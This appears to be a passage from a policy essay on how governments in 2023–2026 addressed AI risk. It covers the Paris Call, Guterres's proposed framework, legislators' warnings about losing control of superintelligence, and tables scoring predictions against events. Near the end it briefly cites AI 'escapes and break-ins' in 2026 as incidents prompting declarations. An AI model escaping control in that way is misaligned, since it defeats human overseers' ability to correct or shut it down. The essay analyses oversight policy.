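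President Macron hosted the next meeting, on 9 November. It produced a declaration, the Paris Call, that covers both kinds of danger. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) mentions hacking and dangerous weapons, and also "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

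The promises are weaker in detail. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories recognised the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with sharing reports of serious incidents. They agreed on no common limits for risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

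Stanciuc lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories, and the Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not, although both had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Neither the United States nor China signed. The American government knew what it was declining to sign, because Bessent took part in the discussions.

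The United States did join an agreement with eight partners that month. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, describes an effort to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China. The American government joined this agreement within about a week of staying out of a declaration about dangers from AI itself.

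On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and said governments were too often playing catch-up, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the deadline.

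He spoke to the UN Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he again asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks. But he began his discussion of specific dangers to peace with AI on the battlefield and in nuclear command, followed by falsehoods. In that part of the speech, "human control" meant that a person should make the decision to kill. A diplomat can support that without having a view on whether people could stop a superintelligence.

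The table compares what the main documents since 2023 cover.

| Document | Misuse by people | Loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Binding |
| Norwegian and Finnish call, September 2026 | Not in detail | Yes, its main subject | Voluntary |
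| White House accord, September 2026 | Not its main subject | Partly, through limits on unintended system access | Voluntary |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |

Since 2023, governments have been willing to mention loss of control over AI in official texts, but much less willing to attach obligations to it. The obligations that do exist, in Europe and a few American states, concern transparency and risk management, and none of them depends on China's consent.

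### Politicians who speak openly about extinction

Some politicians take the danger seriously. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, and three years later she signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. In the US Senate, Chuck Schumer organised a series of private forums on AI that autumn, including one on "doomsday scenarios".

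In June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda used a House committee hearing on AI competition with China to raise a danger to everyone. She called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats the country faced, and asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of such a system and leave the whole world to deal with it.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that September to make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme. The tests would cover loss of control as well as misuse by adversaries. Senator Bernie Sanders has also warned that people might be unable to control AI. Concern about losing control of AI therefore crosses party lines, even among politicians who agree on little else.

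By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians, a small minority, had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI, which runs the campaign, warns of extinction from superintelligence. One supporter, the former defence secretary Des Browne, compared the danger with that of nuclear war. MPs also debated AI safety in December. The governing Labour Party had already promised binding rules on these systems in its 2024 manifesto, but it had not yet introduced a bill.

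A politician can repeat a warning about existential risk from AI and still give priority to something else, as Senator Blumenthal did in the Senate in May 2023. He read out an old remark by Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and said that the effect on jobs was his own biggest nightmare. His priorities evidently changed, because he later became one of the senators most active on the risk of losing control of AI.

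In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the most powerful AI models to address extreme risks. Their proposal was limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It covered catastrophes that had not yet happened, but only those caused by people.

### How the predictions did

| Feature of the danger | Best evidence for its prediction | Best evidence against it | Score |
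|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains from prevention | Nearly all measures were cheap | Norway and Finland took the lead, though at little cost | Mostly right |
| Distance in time | Action rose with shorter forecasts in 2023 and 2026 | The United States did less in early 2025 | Weak |
| No precedent | Leaders cited incidents in September 2026 | Bletchley and California's law came first | Half right |
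| No enemy | American policy concentrated on hackers and China | European and state laws cover loss of control | Right about Washington, less so elsewhere |
| Great-power rivalry | The United States and China accepted no binding limit | They signed at Bletchley and agreed on an incident channel | Right about binding limits |

The American government built up oversight of AI in 2023 and dismantled much of it in early 2025, though in both periods forecast timelines had recently become shorter and no AI system had caused a disaster. This reversal can be explained by a change of president but not by the threat's distance or lack of precedent, which suggests that the beliefs and allies of the people in office matter more than the general features of the danger. Sears's theory also gives leaders' beliefs and domestic groups a large role.

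The United States and China were rivals throughout this period, so rivalry alone can't explain why policy changed. It better explains why policy didn't go further. The two governments agreed on measures that didn't affect their relative positions, such as a communication channel for incidents. They had also agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up anything it planned to build. But nobody knows whether they would have accepted limits if they had trusted each other, since the American government also refused to restrain its companies through domestic law, which required no agreement with another country.

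The prediction about enemies is most accurate about who received authority. American officials gave the work to intelligence and security agencies, and even Britain, which kept its research on loss of control, described its institute's purpose in terms of attackers. The prediction is less accurate about what governments were willing to put in writing.

Governments made many declarations in the autumn of 2026, after that year's escapes and break-ins, but the incidents may not have been the only cause. Within the same few months, forecast AI timelines were getting shorter, several AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and American voters were about to elect a new Congress. Each of these could also have pushed governments towards the declarations, so that autumn is weaker evidence than it looks that governments wait for incidents.
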